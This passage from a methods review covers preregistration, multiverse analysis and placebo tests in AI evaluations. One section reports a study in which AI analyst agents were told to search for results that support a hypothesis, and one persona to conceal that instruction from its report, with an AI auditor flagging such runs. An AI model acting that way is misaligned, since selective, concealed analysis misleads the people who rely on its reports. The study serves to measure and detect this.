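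Planted effects can also reveal differences between procedures that a placebo test misses. Li and Ni's procedure and a simpler method that averages results across the prompt settings had family-wise error rates of 5.1% and 4.3% in simulated benchmarks without differences. Li and Ni then planted reversals, in which one model is better without solved examples in the prompt and the other is better with them. Their procedure detected 68.3% of the reversals and named no winner for the rest. The averaging method, which cannot report a reversal, named one model as better overall for 64.6% of the pairs. But when one model was better in both settings, the averaging method detected nearly all the differences, while Li and Ni's procedure detected 89.5%.

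Analysts also choose the size and shape of the planted effect. A 20% slowdown on every task is easier to find than one that affects only long tasks, so the measured power applies only to the kind of effect planted. Analysts can plant several plausible kinds, preferably including the smallest effect that would change a decision.

Planted effects also show how much power a search loses once the analyst corrects for it. In the example with the split test set, suppose a single test on the whole set would detect the true difference 80% of the time. An evaluator who tests the whole set and both halves has to raise the cut-off to 2.32, and detects the difference about 73% of the time, because the two extra tests do not make up for the higher cut-off. An evaluator who commits to the whole-set test before seeing the data keeps both the 5% false-positive rate and the 80% power.

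## The case for fixing the analysis before the data exist

To preregister a study, a researcher publicly commits to one analysis before collecting any data, by filing a time-stamped document that sets out the hypothesis, methods and planned analysis. Supporters of preregistration would rather prevent a search through possible analyses than measure how many false positives it produces. A full-search placebo can repeat a search only if someone has written it down as a rule, and few analysts could write down every choice they made by hand while looking at the data. Filing a plan in advance removes the need to reconstruct those choices.

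Medical researchers have registered trials for decades, and ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted the practice after large projects failed to replicate many of their field's findings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes extending it to experiments in which language models replace human participants, and provides a template.

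### What the plan has to fix

| Part of the plan | What the evaluator writes down | What an open choice allows |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The benchmark version and the exact items, or the number of people and tasks | Reporting whichever half of a test set shows a difference |
| Exclusions | How to treat refusals, unreadable answers, failed runs and attempts to cheat | Dropping refusals because that changes which model wins |
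| Prompts | The full text, with temperature, token limits and retry rules | Rewording the prompt until the result appears |
| Judge model | Its exact version, its prompt, and what happens when it refuses or judges disagree | Switching to a judge that prefers one system |
| Estimator | The primary outcome, the adjustments, the test and the cut-off | Picking from the 19% to 34% slowdowns in METR's developer trial |
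| Stopping rule | The number of runs, or a schedule of early looks with stricter cut-offs | Adding runs until the difference becomes significant |

Vaccaro asks researchers to specify prompts word for word, because small changes in wording or format can change a model's answers. Researchers who use a model through a provider's interface should also record the access date, since providers can alter a model without renaming it. The plan may include early looks at the data if it sets a stricter significance threshold to account for them. With two tests, one halfway through data collection and one at the end, a threshold of about 2.9% for each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

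An analyst who preregisters chooses which test will count before seeing any p-values. If that test is valid and no difference exists, its p-value will be 0.05 or lower only 5% of the time. Other specifications may well give significant results on the same data, but the analyst can't present them as the planned test.

Preregistration does not make an invalid test valid. A researcher who commits in advance to a paired t-test on 30 rounds of cross-validation will still get false positives about 77% of the time, the rate in simulations by Zeng and colleagues. In the annotation study by Baumann and colleagues, a researcher who searches the seven best models has a false-positive rate of 69.7%. Preregistration would lower that to between 26% and 33%, the rate for someone who picks one model and prompt blindly. Lowering it further to 5% takes human annotations and a correction for the model's bias.

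Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Preregistered studies in psychology have smaller effects and more null results than other studies, according to research that Vaccaro cites. Trying fewer analyses would produce this pattern, but so could other differences, because researchers choose whether to register, and those who do may also run larger studies or test riskier hypotheses.

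### Cheap experiments with many choices

Vaccaro argues for fixing the analysis in advance because experiments on a language model's behaviour are cheap to repeat and leave many choices open. A researcher can try another version in seconds for a few cents, and readers won't learn of the versions that failed. Experiments with people also leave many choices open, but each new attempt requires recruiting and paying participants. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their items and scoring are mostly fixed.

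To show how far analyst choices can move a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The test used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On the anchoring index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores ranged across the specifications from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

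This range is not a false-positive rate, because nobody knows the true amount of anchoring in each case. Part of the range may reflect real differences, since one model may anchor on a question where another does not. But it shows why a claim that a result holds "across three models" can mislead. Nine models contain 84 sets of three, and a researcher who has tested all nine can report only three whose results agree.

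Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes half a minute. They argue that registration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from searching for a version that gives the result they want. Vaccaro replies that registration is needed to discourage this search when cost no longer does. Another objection is that machine-learning researchers already publish their code, so anyone who doubts a cheap experiment can run it again. Vaccaro answers that a rerun shows only whether the same pipeline gives the same numbers, which it will even if the author chose the prompt to get them. A sceptic could try other prompts, but reviewers rarely have the time or budget, whereas the author already knows which ones failed.

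### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

In a trial with people, the data don't exist until participants take part, so researchers can't fit a plan to the data if they register it beforehand. But with a released model, a researcher can try a hundred prompts in an afternoon, register the one that gave the desired result, and run it again the next day. If the items and settings are the same, the second run will give nearly the same answers, and the registration will look sound.

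Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis, and attest that data collection hasn't begun. Researchers can still lie, but a public record makes lying riskier.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, remove the opportunity instead:

1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, trying as many versions as they like.
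2. The researcher registers the finished procedure, along with the kinds of future model that will qualify and a rule for choosing among them.
3. The researcher waits for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

The criteria in step 2 must let an outsider decide whether any new release qualifies. They can include a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on unreadable answers. The researcher must also specify what happens if a company launches a new family of models. For someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, with the four large providers in the study eligible, the median wait for an eligible release was about ten days.

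### Two effects that could not be real

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. In the first, a model reads 100 peer reviews written in 2020 for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and judges whether a person or an AI wrote each one. Public chatbots did not exist then, so they take the true share of AI-written reviews to be 0%. In the second, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories, to test a researcher's claim that an intervention made people eat less. Nobody received any intervention. The second day had fewer calories in 49% of these pairs, and in 50% of the 9,161 pairs in the full data set.

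The simulated researcher could choose among 11 configurations. Some used leading prompts, such as telling the model that polished wording may indicate AI, or that healthier substitutions are likely on the second day. Others added solved examples, changed the randomness of the output, or presented ten items at once. Thomas and colleagues ran all 11 on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a result as a "hack" if a model marked at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also crossed the threshold on the next model released.

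| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks among all usable runs | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Hacks that recurred on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Hacks that the protocol stopped | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

The 95% intervals for the last row are 54% to 88% and 58% to 84%. Most of these results come from models that were already available. To test the procedure on a new model, Thomas and colleagues registered it on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had crossed a threshold on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier results but adds little precision, because all seven outcomes depend on one new model and six of them use the same 100 diary pairs.

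A hack in this study need not be statistically significant. With 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed would pick the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of runs. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 59%, and only two of the 184 usable diary runs reached that, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The diary task therefore provides little evidence about what happens to results that were initially significant.

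The third row of the table helps to interpret the fourth. On the diaries, a configuration that had crossed the threshold on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for all usable runs, so choosing a configuration for its high score gave almost no advantage on a new model. Registration can only remove that advantage, so it would leave the 24% rate, which comes from a lenient threshold. On the reviews, configurations found by searching crossed the threshold again at about twice the overall rate, so part of the advantage carried over, though 23 cases are too few to establish how much.

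Thomas and colleagues also checked whether real effects survive the protocol. They resampled the diary pairs so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of them. An effect found with one model reappeared with the next model about as often as it did in a repeat measurement with the same model.

Waiting for a newer model without registering would not have given the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration crossed a threshold with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a determined researcher could have tried many more configurations.

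The protocol suits studies that use a language model as an instrument, because next month's model will work as well as today's. It is less useful for evaluating a particular model, since testing their successors would not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol can complete longer tasks than Claude Opus 4.6. That evaluation needs another source of unseen data, such as new test items or new participants. The guarantee also fails for anyone who can use a model before its release, including the company that makes it.

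### What reporting proposals ask for

Current proposals for reporting AI evaluations mention preregistration but mostly leave it to other systems. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published results, benchmark descriptions and model details into one record. Its reporting framework includes preregistration of the design, but the cards include only what evaluators are likely to publish, and commitments made before a run stay in linked registries.

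The cards also show that comparing a result with a plan would be hard. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the temperature or the prompt template. If a report omits the prompt template, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator used the registered one.

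Randomised studies of people using AI are closer to the trials that registries were built for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that the field has no design or reporting standards for such studies and points researchers to the registries and guidelines of medicine and the social sciences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) begins to fill that gap with 33 guidelines. It recommends that researchers name a single primary outcome before the experiment, register all scoring criteria, and set numerical rules for stopping data collection. If they have to change a metric midway, they should report both the original and the revised analysis.

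The guidelines also lower the cut-off for new causal claims to 0.005. This offers some protection if analysts search for a positive result anyway, since ten independent tries at that cut-off have about a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive. However, keeping 80% power at the lower cut-off requires about 70% more data. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves AI studies, and experience in medicine gives reason for caution. *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that published clinical trials of AI still don't fully follow the reporting standards made for them.

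### Failures, surprises and departures from the plan

Evaluation pipelines can break in unexpected ways, such as when a model refuses half the items or a benchmark turns out to be too easy. Registration can cover many of these failures with conditional rules. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher switches to harder items from a reserve set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Thomas and colleagues registered rules to rerun each unreadable answer once, drop it if it was still unreadable, and discard a model's results if more than half of its answers were unusable. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave no usable results on the diaries, so the last rule excluded it there without anyone deciding after seeing its answers.

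A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. The highest rate in the diary task, 62.9%, corresponds to 39 of only 62 usable answers. If a model fails to give a usable answer more often on certain kinds of diary, dropping those failures changes which pairs the result describes.

Researchers will sometimes have to depart from the plan because something happens that none of its rules cover. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a set of studies that an AI agent designed and ran under a person's direction, is an example of careful but imperfect record-keeping. With two exceptions, the agent registered every study that involved model calls before the first call, and it recorded planned changes as numbered amendments. The paper discloses that one amendment came after two pilot readings it was meant to govern, and that other departures were discovered only later, including a check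 for leaked answers that was narrower than the registered one.

When researchers don't disclose departures from their plan, someone has to compare the paper with the plan, and a registry doesn't do that by itself. The trial guidelines therefore treat independent verification as a separate step from sharing materials. Researchers can also register several plans secretly and report only the ones that succeed. If each searched configuration had an independent 27% chance of recurring on the next model, a researcher who registered five would have about an 80% chance of at least one success to report. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or publishing every plan after a delay.

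Unplanned exploration has also produced important findings about how models behave, and critics worry that registration would discourage it. Under Vaccaro's proposal, researchers can keep exploring if they label the results as exploratory and test the promising ones in a new registered study. Only the p-value from the follow-up then carries a guarantee. A follow-up experiment on models usually takes few resources, but a trial with developers or biologists may take months, and a finding about a fast-changing tool could be out of date before anyone confirms it.

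### Models that share an error

The next-model protocol works only if the new model makes different mistakes from the old one, and models from the same company often repeat the same mistakes. One prompt for the review task described AI detection as promising and gave the model rules for unclear cases. With this prompt, five successive OpenAI models, from GPT 5 to GPT 5.4, marked between 3% and 8% of the reviews as AI-written, and only GPT 5.5 fell below the threshold. A researcher who registered that prompt for "the next OpenAI model" would have confirmed a false result four times out of five.

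When Thomas and colleagues restricted the analysis to one provider at a time, the protocol still stopped at least half of the hacks for each, but some of these figures come from very few cases. They recommend naming several providers in the plan. This helps only to the extent that the providers' models make different mistakes, and Baumann and colleagues found that even models from different families tend to make the same annotation mistakes on the same texts. An error shared by all current models would pass the test every time, and the registration would make the resulting finding look more credible.

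A registered result also describes only one specification. If Vaccaro had registered only one of the 2,430 anchoring specifications, the test could have kept its 5% false-positive rate while providing almost no information about the others. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining their results, and reporting every result.

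## The case for reporting every defensible analysis

A preregistered plan still singles out one specification. If a dozen others were just as defensible when the analyst filed the plan, the result depends partly on which one the analyst happened to pick, and readers can't tell how much. Supporters of multiverse analysis argue that no specification deserves special treatment, so they estimate all the defensible ones and publish every result.

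### From a list of choices to a spread of results

Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 as a way to rerun an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Researchers now vary the estimator as well. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe the procedure. The analyst lists the choices, finds legitimate alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs the analysis on all the rest. With *K* choices, where choice *i* has *o*ᵢ options, there are at most

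*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*_K

specifications. In one of their examples, they re-examined a finding that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. They varied six choices, including the keywords that identify an article about China and the statistical model, which gave 144 specifications. Every estimate had the published sign, but some of the 95% intervals included zero.

Analysts usually show the results in one of two ways. A specification curve sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks below each one the options that produced it. A density plot shows only how many specifications gave each estimate. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn that a density plot looks like a probability distribution but isn't one. An estimate can be common because many combinations of options lead to it, which doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

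Reporting every defensible analysis is often most useful for showing which choices change the estimate. For example, one regression analysis found that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and colleagues estimated 1,728 specifications and showed that this finding depends on choices such as whether to remove outliers. Readers can then judge those choices instead of arguing about robustness in general.

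### Why the share of significant results is not an error rate

The share of specifications that are significant can be a misleading summary of a multiverse. It describes many analyses of one data set, whereas a false-positive rate describes how one procedure behaves over many data sets. If every test is valid and no difference exists, the share averages 5% over many data sets. In any single data set it can be far higher, because the specifications reuse the same observations and so tend to produce false positives together.

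For a large number of specifications whose test statistics are jointly normal and equally correlated, the chance of a large share when no difference exists is:

| Correlation between specifications | At least 30% significant | At least 50% significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Even if half of the specifications are significant, the evidence may be only slightly stronger than a single p-value of 0.05. A low share of significant specifications is also ambiguous. If every specification is sound and has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, on average only 30% of them will be significant.

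Published findings often hold in only a small share of defensible specifications. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers in 62,409 specifications. For papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of specifications kept the published sign, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. Gao and Xiao caution that a credible study need not hold in every defensible specification, since some options add noise or change what the estimate measures. The agents also had to rebuild most of the data sets, and they reproduced only 42% of the original estimates. The average share of specifications that met both criteria was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the others, so some of the apparent fragility may come from the rebuilding.

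### Five thousand analyses by AI agents

Many-analyst studies explore the same variation by giving one data set to independent teams. In the best-known example, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and the other nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) replaced the human teams with AI analysts, language-model agents that carry out an analysis and report a conclusion.

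Bertran and colleagues paired each of three data sets with a hypothesis: the referee data with the hypothesis that dark-skinned players get more red cards, METR's developer trial with the hypothesis that AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer, and a long-running survey of American voters with the hypothesis that people who watch more television news have policy positions closer to their stated ideology. They fixed the quantity to estimate for each hypothesis, so that analysts could not disagree merely because they had measured different things. The analysts chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which model to fit.

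Four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Qwen3 family, each worked under five personas set by the prompt. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. A fourth, called confirmation-seeking, was told to search exhaustively for the defensible specification that best supported the hypothesis, to use one-sided tests and not to correct for the number of attempts. The fifth was given the same instructions in stronger terms and told not to mention them in its report.

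A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and looked for invented results, a wrongly defined quantity or missing uncertainty. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs by the neutral, doubting and believing personas, and 53% to 57% of runs by the two confirmation-seeking personas.

The share of runs in which the hypothesis was declared supported differed between the doubting persona and the strongest confirmation-seeking persona. The gap was 34 percentage points on the voter survey, 66 points on METR's trial, and between the two on the referee data. Dropping the runs that failed the audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them. On the voter survey, estimates from the runs that passed ranged from negative to positive.

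These gaps mainly measure the effect of ordering an analyst to search. Merely telling it that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The gaps are also not false-positive rates, because nobody knows the correct answer for any of the three data sets. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps differ because the underlying effects differ in strength. That would fit METR's trial, whose published result is so close to the 5% cut-off that a small change of method can move it to the other side.

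The audit also has limits. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the four analysts, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to evaluate such auditors. AI analysts may also share blind spots, so the range of their results may not match the range human experts would produce.

In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one of the human teams that had studied the referees, and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the choices missing from the team's report mattered little. An evaluator could check in the same way whether a written plan leaves important choices open. Bertran and colleagues also want every AI-generated analysis to come with a specification curve and the exact prompts.

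### Ten published papers

Using many analysts to find the defensible specifications is inefficient, because most of them rediscover the same ones. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, saw this in a pilot with 150 agents and then divided the work among four agents. One lists the choices available in a published paper's analysis. Before anyone has seen an estimate, a second grades every option as valid, questionable or invalid and picks the method for computing p-values. A third runs the resulting specifications, and a fourth checks the code.

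They applied this to ten papers from a management journal and reproduced the main estimate of each. The ten multiverses contain 1,755 specifications. Gao and Xiao do not name the papers, but five of them illustrate how differently a multiverse can turn out:

| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Published sign and p < 0.05 | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | How to define the outcome |
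| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Whether standard errors allow for units that received the treatment together |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Whether units already treated can serve as controls |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Whether the p-value comes from redrawing the random assignment |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Whether the "effect" also appears before the treatment |

The sign of an estimate is usually more stable across specifications than its statistical significance. The percentages mean different things from paper to paper. In Paper C, the 3% comes largely from a single correction. The paper had treated related units as independent, an error similar to resampling individual tasks when each developer has done many. Using the appropriate standard errors raises the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, while the typical estimate remains at least as large as the published one. Most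 of the specifications therefore agree about the effect, but the data are too limited to confirm it.

Paper J shows the opposite problem. Nearly half of its specifications (91) support the published claim, but 90 of those also show an effect before the treatment happened. When specifications share a bias, their agreement doesn't indicate whether the claim is true.

Five of the ten papers make an explicit statement about robustness that their own data do not support. One says its results hold under a different way of computing standard errors, but every main result loses significance under that method. The sample is too small and too selective to show how common this is, since Gao and Xiao chose three papers while building the system and two more for their subject matter. Each assessment cost between $28 and $96 in model use.

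### Error that more data cannot remove

When a language model scores the answers in an evaluation, the evaluator can cross prompts and judge models in the same way as other choices. Messing uses such crossed designs to divide the error of an average score into its sources. In simplified form, with *N* test items, *V* versions of the prompt and *M* judges, the variance of the average is

σ²_item/*N* + σ²_prompt/*V* + σ²_judge/*M* + interactions and noise

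Adding items shrinks the first term and leaves the second and third unchanged. Only averaging over more prompts and judges reduces those.

Suppose a score based on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.5 points from item sampling, and scores vary between judges with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one judge, the total error is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points. Using ten times as many items reduces it only to 2.1 points, while averaging the scores of three judges on the original 1,000 items reduces it to 1.9.

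The largest source of variance depends on the task. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance to the choice of judge and another 16.7% to judges disagreeing about particular items. Prompt wording by itself accounts for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, about 80% of the variance comes from the items and less than 3% from the prompts. The safety figures are based on only three judges, which is very few for estimating how much judges vary in general. However, the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

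Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error on the safety benchmark by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%. Other simulations were based on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and judge contained the target value only 78% of the time.

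In a comparison between two models, however, a judge's overall strictness cancels out. The judge can still bias the result by favouring one model's answers, and Messing notes that the framework does not yet capture this interaction between judge and model.

### Which specifications belong in the multiverse

Deciding which specifications are defensible is itself an analyst choice. An analyst can make a weak result look robust by leaving out specifications that overturn it, or make a sound result look fragile by adding bad ones. According to Linde and colleagues, Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that political science findings are not robust. Auspurg objected that many of these specifications violated the assumptions of regression analysis, and found that the estimates became more stable without them.

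Even if every option is defensible, the share of significant results depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. In Paper A, 58% of the specifications that use the published outcome definition are significant, compared with 2% of those that use the alternative, or 30% overall. If the analyst added a third definition that behaved like the second, the overall share would fall to about 21%, even though the data and the effect were unchanged.

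Gao and Xiao repeated all ten assessments with a model from another company to test how much the results depend on which model draws up the list of specifications. The two models gave the same grade to 221 of 334 matched options (66%) and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. For Paper I, the second model never proposed one of the control variables, and the share of specifications supporting the published claim rose from 10% to 46%. For Paper H, it preferred a different way of computing p-values, and the share rose from 0% to 38%. Preregistering the list would stop an analyst from adjusting it after seeing results, and combining lists from several models would make omissions less likely. Neither step would settle which method is right where experts disagree.

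Another objection is that different specifications may estimate different quantities. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, agents had to measure how trading volume in a stock fund had changed over ten years. Agents that counted dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be correct, so the gap between them doesn't measure uncertainty about a single answer. Agents that used the same measure agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point. In METR's trial, the typical slowdown per task and the increase in total hours are also different quantities and belong in separate multiverses. Bertran and colleagues avoided much of this problem by fixing the quantity beforehand, and their analysts still disagreed.

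A large multiverse also gives a dishonest analyst more results to pick from. Publishing all of them removes that opportunity only if readers see the whole set. For cases where readers see just one result, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) defines the m-value as the probability that an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Unlike a p-value, the m-value compares the reported result with those of other analyses of the same data, rather than with results the same analysis might give on new data.

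Miao and colleagues had AI agents produce 4,392 specifications for the question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, for about $100. They compared these with results human teams had reported from the same survey. If the human results were typical draws, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods agents seldom try, since about a fifth of the human specifications used methods absent from the agents' set. An m-value also can't show whether a result is true if the defensible analyses share a bias.

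### A joint test over all specifications

Steegen and colleagues did not intend a multiverse to yield a single verdict, but Simonsohn and colleagues wanted one. Reassigning labels can provide it, in the form of a joint p-value for the whole multiverse. The method is the same as for the p-value that corrects for a search, except that the analyst saves a summary of all the results from each reassignment, such as the median estimate or the number of significant specifications, instead of only the best result.

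The earlier example of a test set split into halves shows the effect of reporting every defensible analysis. The halves had *z* = 1.4 and 1.5, and the whole set had *z* = 2.05.

| Summary of the three results | Joint p-value |
|---|---|
| Average of the three statistics | 0.04 |
| Largest statistic | 0.094 |
| Number of significant results | 0.115 |

The average gives the smallest p-value because it reflects that both halves point the same way, while the largest statistic and the count leave out most of that agreement. All three tests are valid, but an evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the results is searching again, so the plan has to specify the summary. A small joint p-value doesn't show which specification is right or how large the effect is.

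Similar tests exist for more complicated models. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) proposes a test that randomly flips the signs of the contributions to each specification's test statistic. It uses the same flips for every specification to preserve the correlation between the test statistics. The test is valid in large samples, and analysts can apply it to any subset of the specifications.

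Redrawing the labels can reveal a bias that the multiverse alone would not. Because Paper H relied on random assignment, Gao and Xiao could redraw the assignments and rerun the paper's specification with no effect present. The estimates averaged about four-fifths of the published effect, rather than zero, because the specification did not adjust for a preexisting difference between subgroups. Adding the adjustment brought the average to zero and reduced the published estimate by about 40%.

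Paper A studied a policy that began on a single date, so there was no random assignment to redraw. Gao and Xiao instead moved that date to 172 other points in time and re-estimated the whole multiverse at each. The joint p-value was 0.035 for the median estimate and 0.006 for the share of significant positive results. With the dates they had first planned to use, which were closer to the real one, the p-values were 0.09 and 0.12. They changed the dates because many of the nearby comparisons included the real policy change. That is a good reason, but the choice of dates determined whether the results were significant. Another AI model, asked to review the method, rejected the test on the ground that calendar dates are not exchangeable.

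## Where placebo tests fail because labels were not assigned at random

People who rely on placebo tests take a false-positive rate near 5% as a reason to believe the real result. Critics respond that this rate applies to the real comparison only if the real labels, like shuffled ones, would carry no information under the null hypothesis, and in many AI evaluations nobody made sure of that. Preregistration and multiverse analysis don't settle the disagreement, because neither removes bias from the comparison.

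### Exchangeability

Exchangeability means that when the null hypothesis is true, the outcomes (*Y*₁, …, *Y*ₙ) have the same joint distribution as (*Y*_π(1), …, *Y*_π(n)) for every reordering π that the test can draw.

Shuffling labels works even when the units differ widely, as in a benchmark that mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones, provided nothing connects a question's difficulty with its label. Random assignment guarantees this condition, and without it the analyst has to assume the condition holds.

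Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model saw a benchmark's old, public items in training. The evaluator writes new items and compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. In fact the model has seen neither set, but the new items happen to be harder, so it answers 70% of the old ones correctly and 65% of the new ones. With *n* items in each set, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.70 × 0.30/*n* + 0.65 × 0.35/*n*)

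which is 4.7 percentage points for 200 items a side and 1.5 points for 2,000. Testing at the 5% level gives these rates:

| Items a side | Differences declared with shuffled labels | Differences declared with the real labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 19% |
| 800 | 5% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 92% |

Shuffling the labels puts about half of the old items and half of the new ones in each group, so both groups have an expected accuracy of 67.5%. This removes both the difference in difficulty and any effect of exposure. The placebo rate is therefore 5% at every sample size, while the real comparison produces false positives more often as the evaluator collects more data. A full-search placebo is falsely reassuring too, because reassigning the labels removes the difference in difficulty before the search begins.

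The test correctly detects that the old items are easier for this model. The mistake is to conclude that exposure made them easier. A placebo test on shuffled labels checks whether the two groups differ, but not why they differ, which is usually what people care about.

### Public questions and rewritten ones

An evaluator can make old and new items more alike by rewriting the old ones. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) took 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and had a language model write two new versions of each, changing only the wording and keeping the facts and the answer. If a model does better on the public wording than on the new versions, it may have seen the public wording in training. But a rewrite can also be slightly harder or less natural than its original. A study they cite found that models with no known exposure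 to the benchmark HellaSwag scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of its items than on the originals.

Their method includes an exact placebo-label check. They wrote private control questions, which no model can have seen, in several versions each. After collecting the answers, they pick one version of each question at random to play the part of the original and compute its advantage over the others. Let *Y*₁ to *Y*_(K+1) be the scores on the *K* + 1 versions, each 1 or 0, and let *T* be their sum. If version *j* plays the original, the advantage is

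*Y*_j − (*T* − *Y*_j)/*K*

Adding this up over all *K* + 1 choices of *j* gives *T* − ((*K* + 1)*T* − *T*)/*K* = *T* − *T* = 0, so the average over all choices is exactly zero, whatever the scores are. For example, if a model gets the first of three versions right and the other two wrong, the three possible advantages are 1, −½ and −½.

The check returned zero for every model that Opoku and Banahene tested. It is worth running because a nonzero result would expose a mistake in the code, the scoring or the handling of the versions. But the identity holds for any set of scores, so the check would also return zero if every rewrite were unanswerable. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that the check does not show that a question with a public history is exchangeable with a newly written version.

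The same relabelling gives a permutation test of whether the public wording has an advantage. They simulated audits of 200 questions without contamination, made the fresh versions harder by a fixed amount, and counted how often the test found a significant advantage at the 5% level.

| How much harder the fresh versions are | Advantage declared |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.9% |
| 2 points | 10.7% |
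| 5 points | 31.5% |
| 8.8 points, the largest gap on any of their control sets | 68.9% |

At a gap of 5 points, this rate is higher than the 19% in the example with old and new items, although both use 200 questions. Comparing versions of the same question removes much of the random variation between questions, and this added precision also makes the test more likely to detect a bias. Opoku and Banahene therefore treat a finding of no advantage as consistent with there being none of any kind, but note that an advantage may come from either contamination or awkward rewriting. In their audit of five open models on the two benchmarks, none of the ten p-values was below 0.16.

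### Choosing which items people annotate

Labels can be related to errors in the outcome as well as to the outcome itself. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives an example with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six language models did (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic. The models' agreement with people was in the range that researchers usually call "substantial".

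Shuffling the topics among the essays would not reveal this bias, because each essay would keep its inflated score. Human annotations do reveal it. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, uses a small annotated sample to estimate the model's average error, then corrects the test for that error and accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate. With 30 human-annotated essays per topic, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays to annotate, the corrected test found a difference 5.0% of the time.

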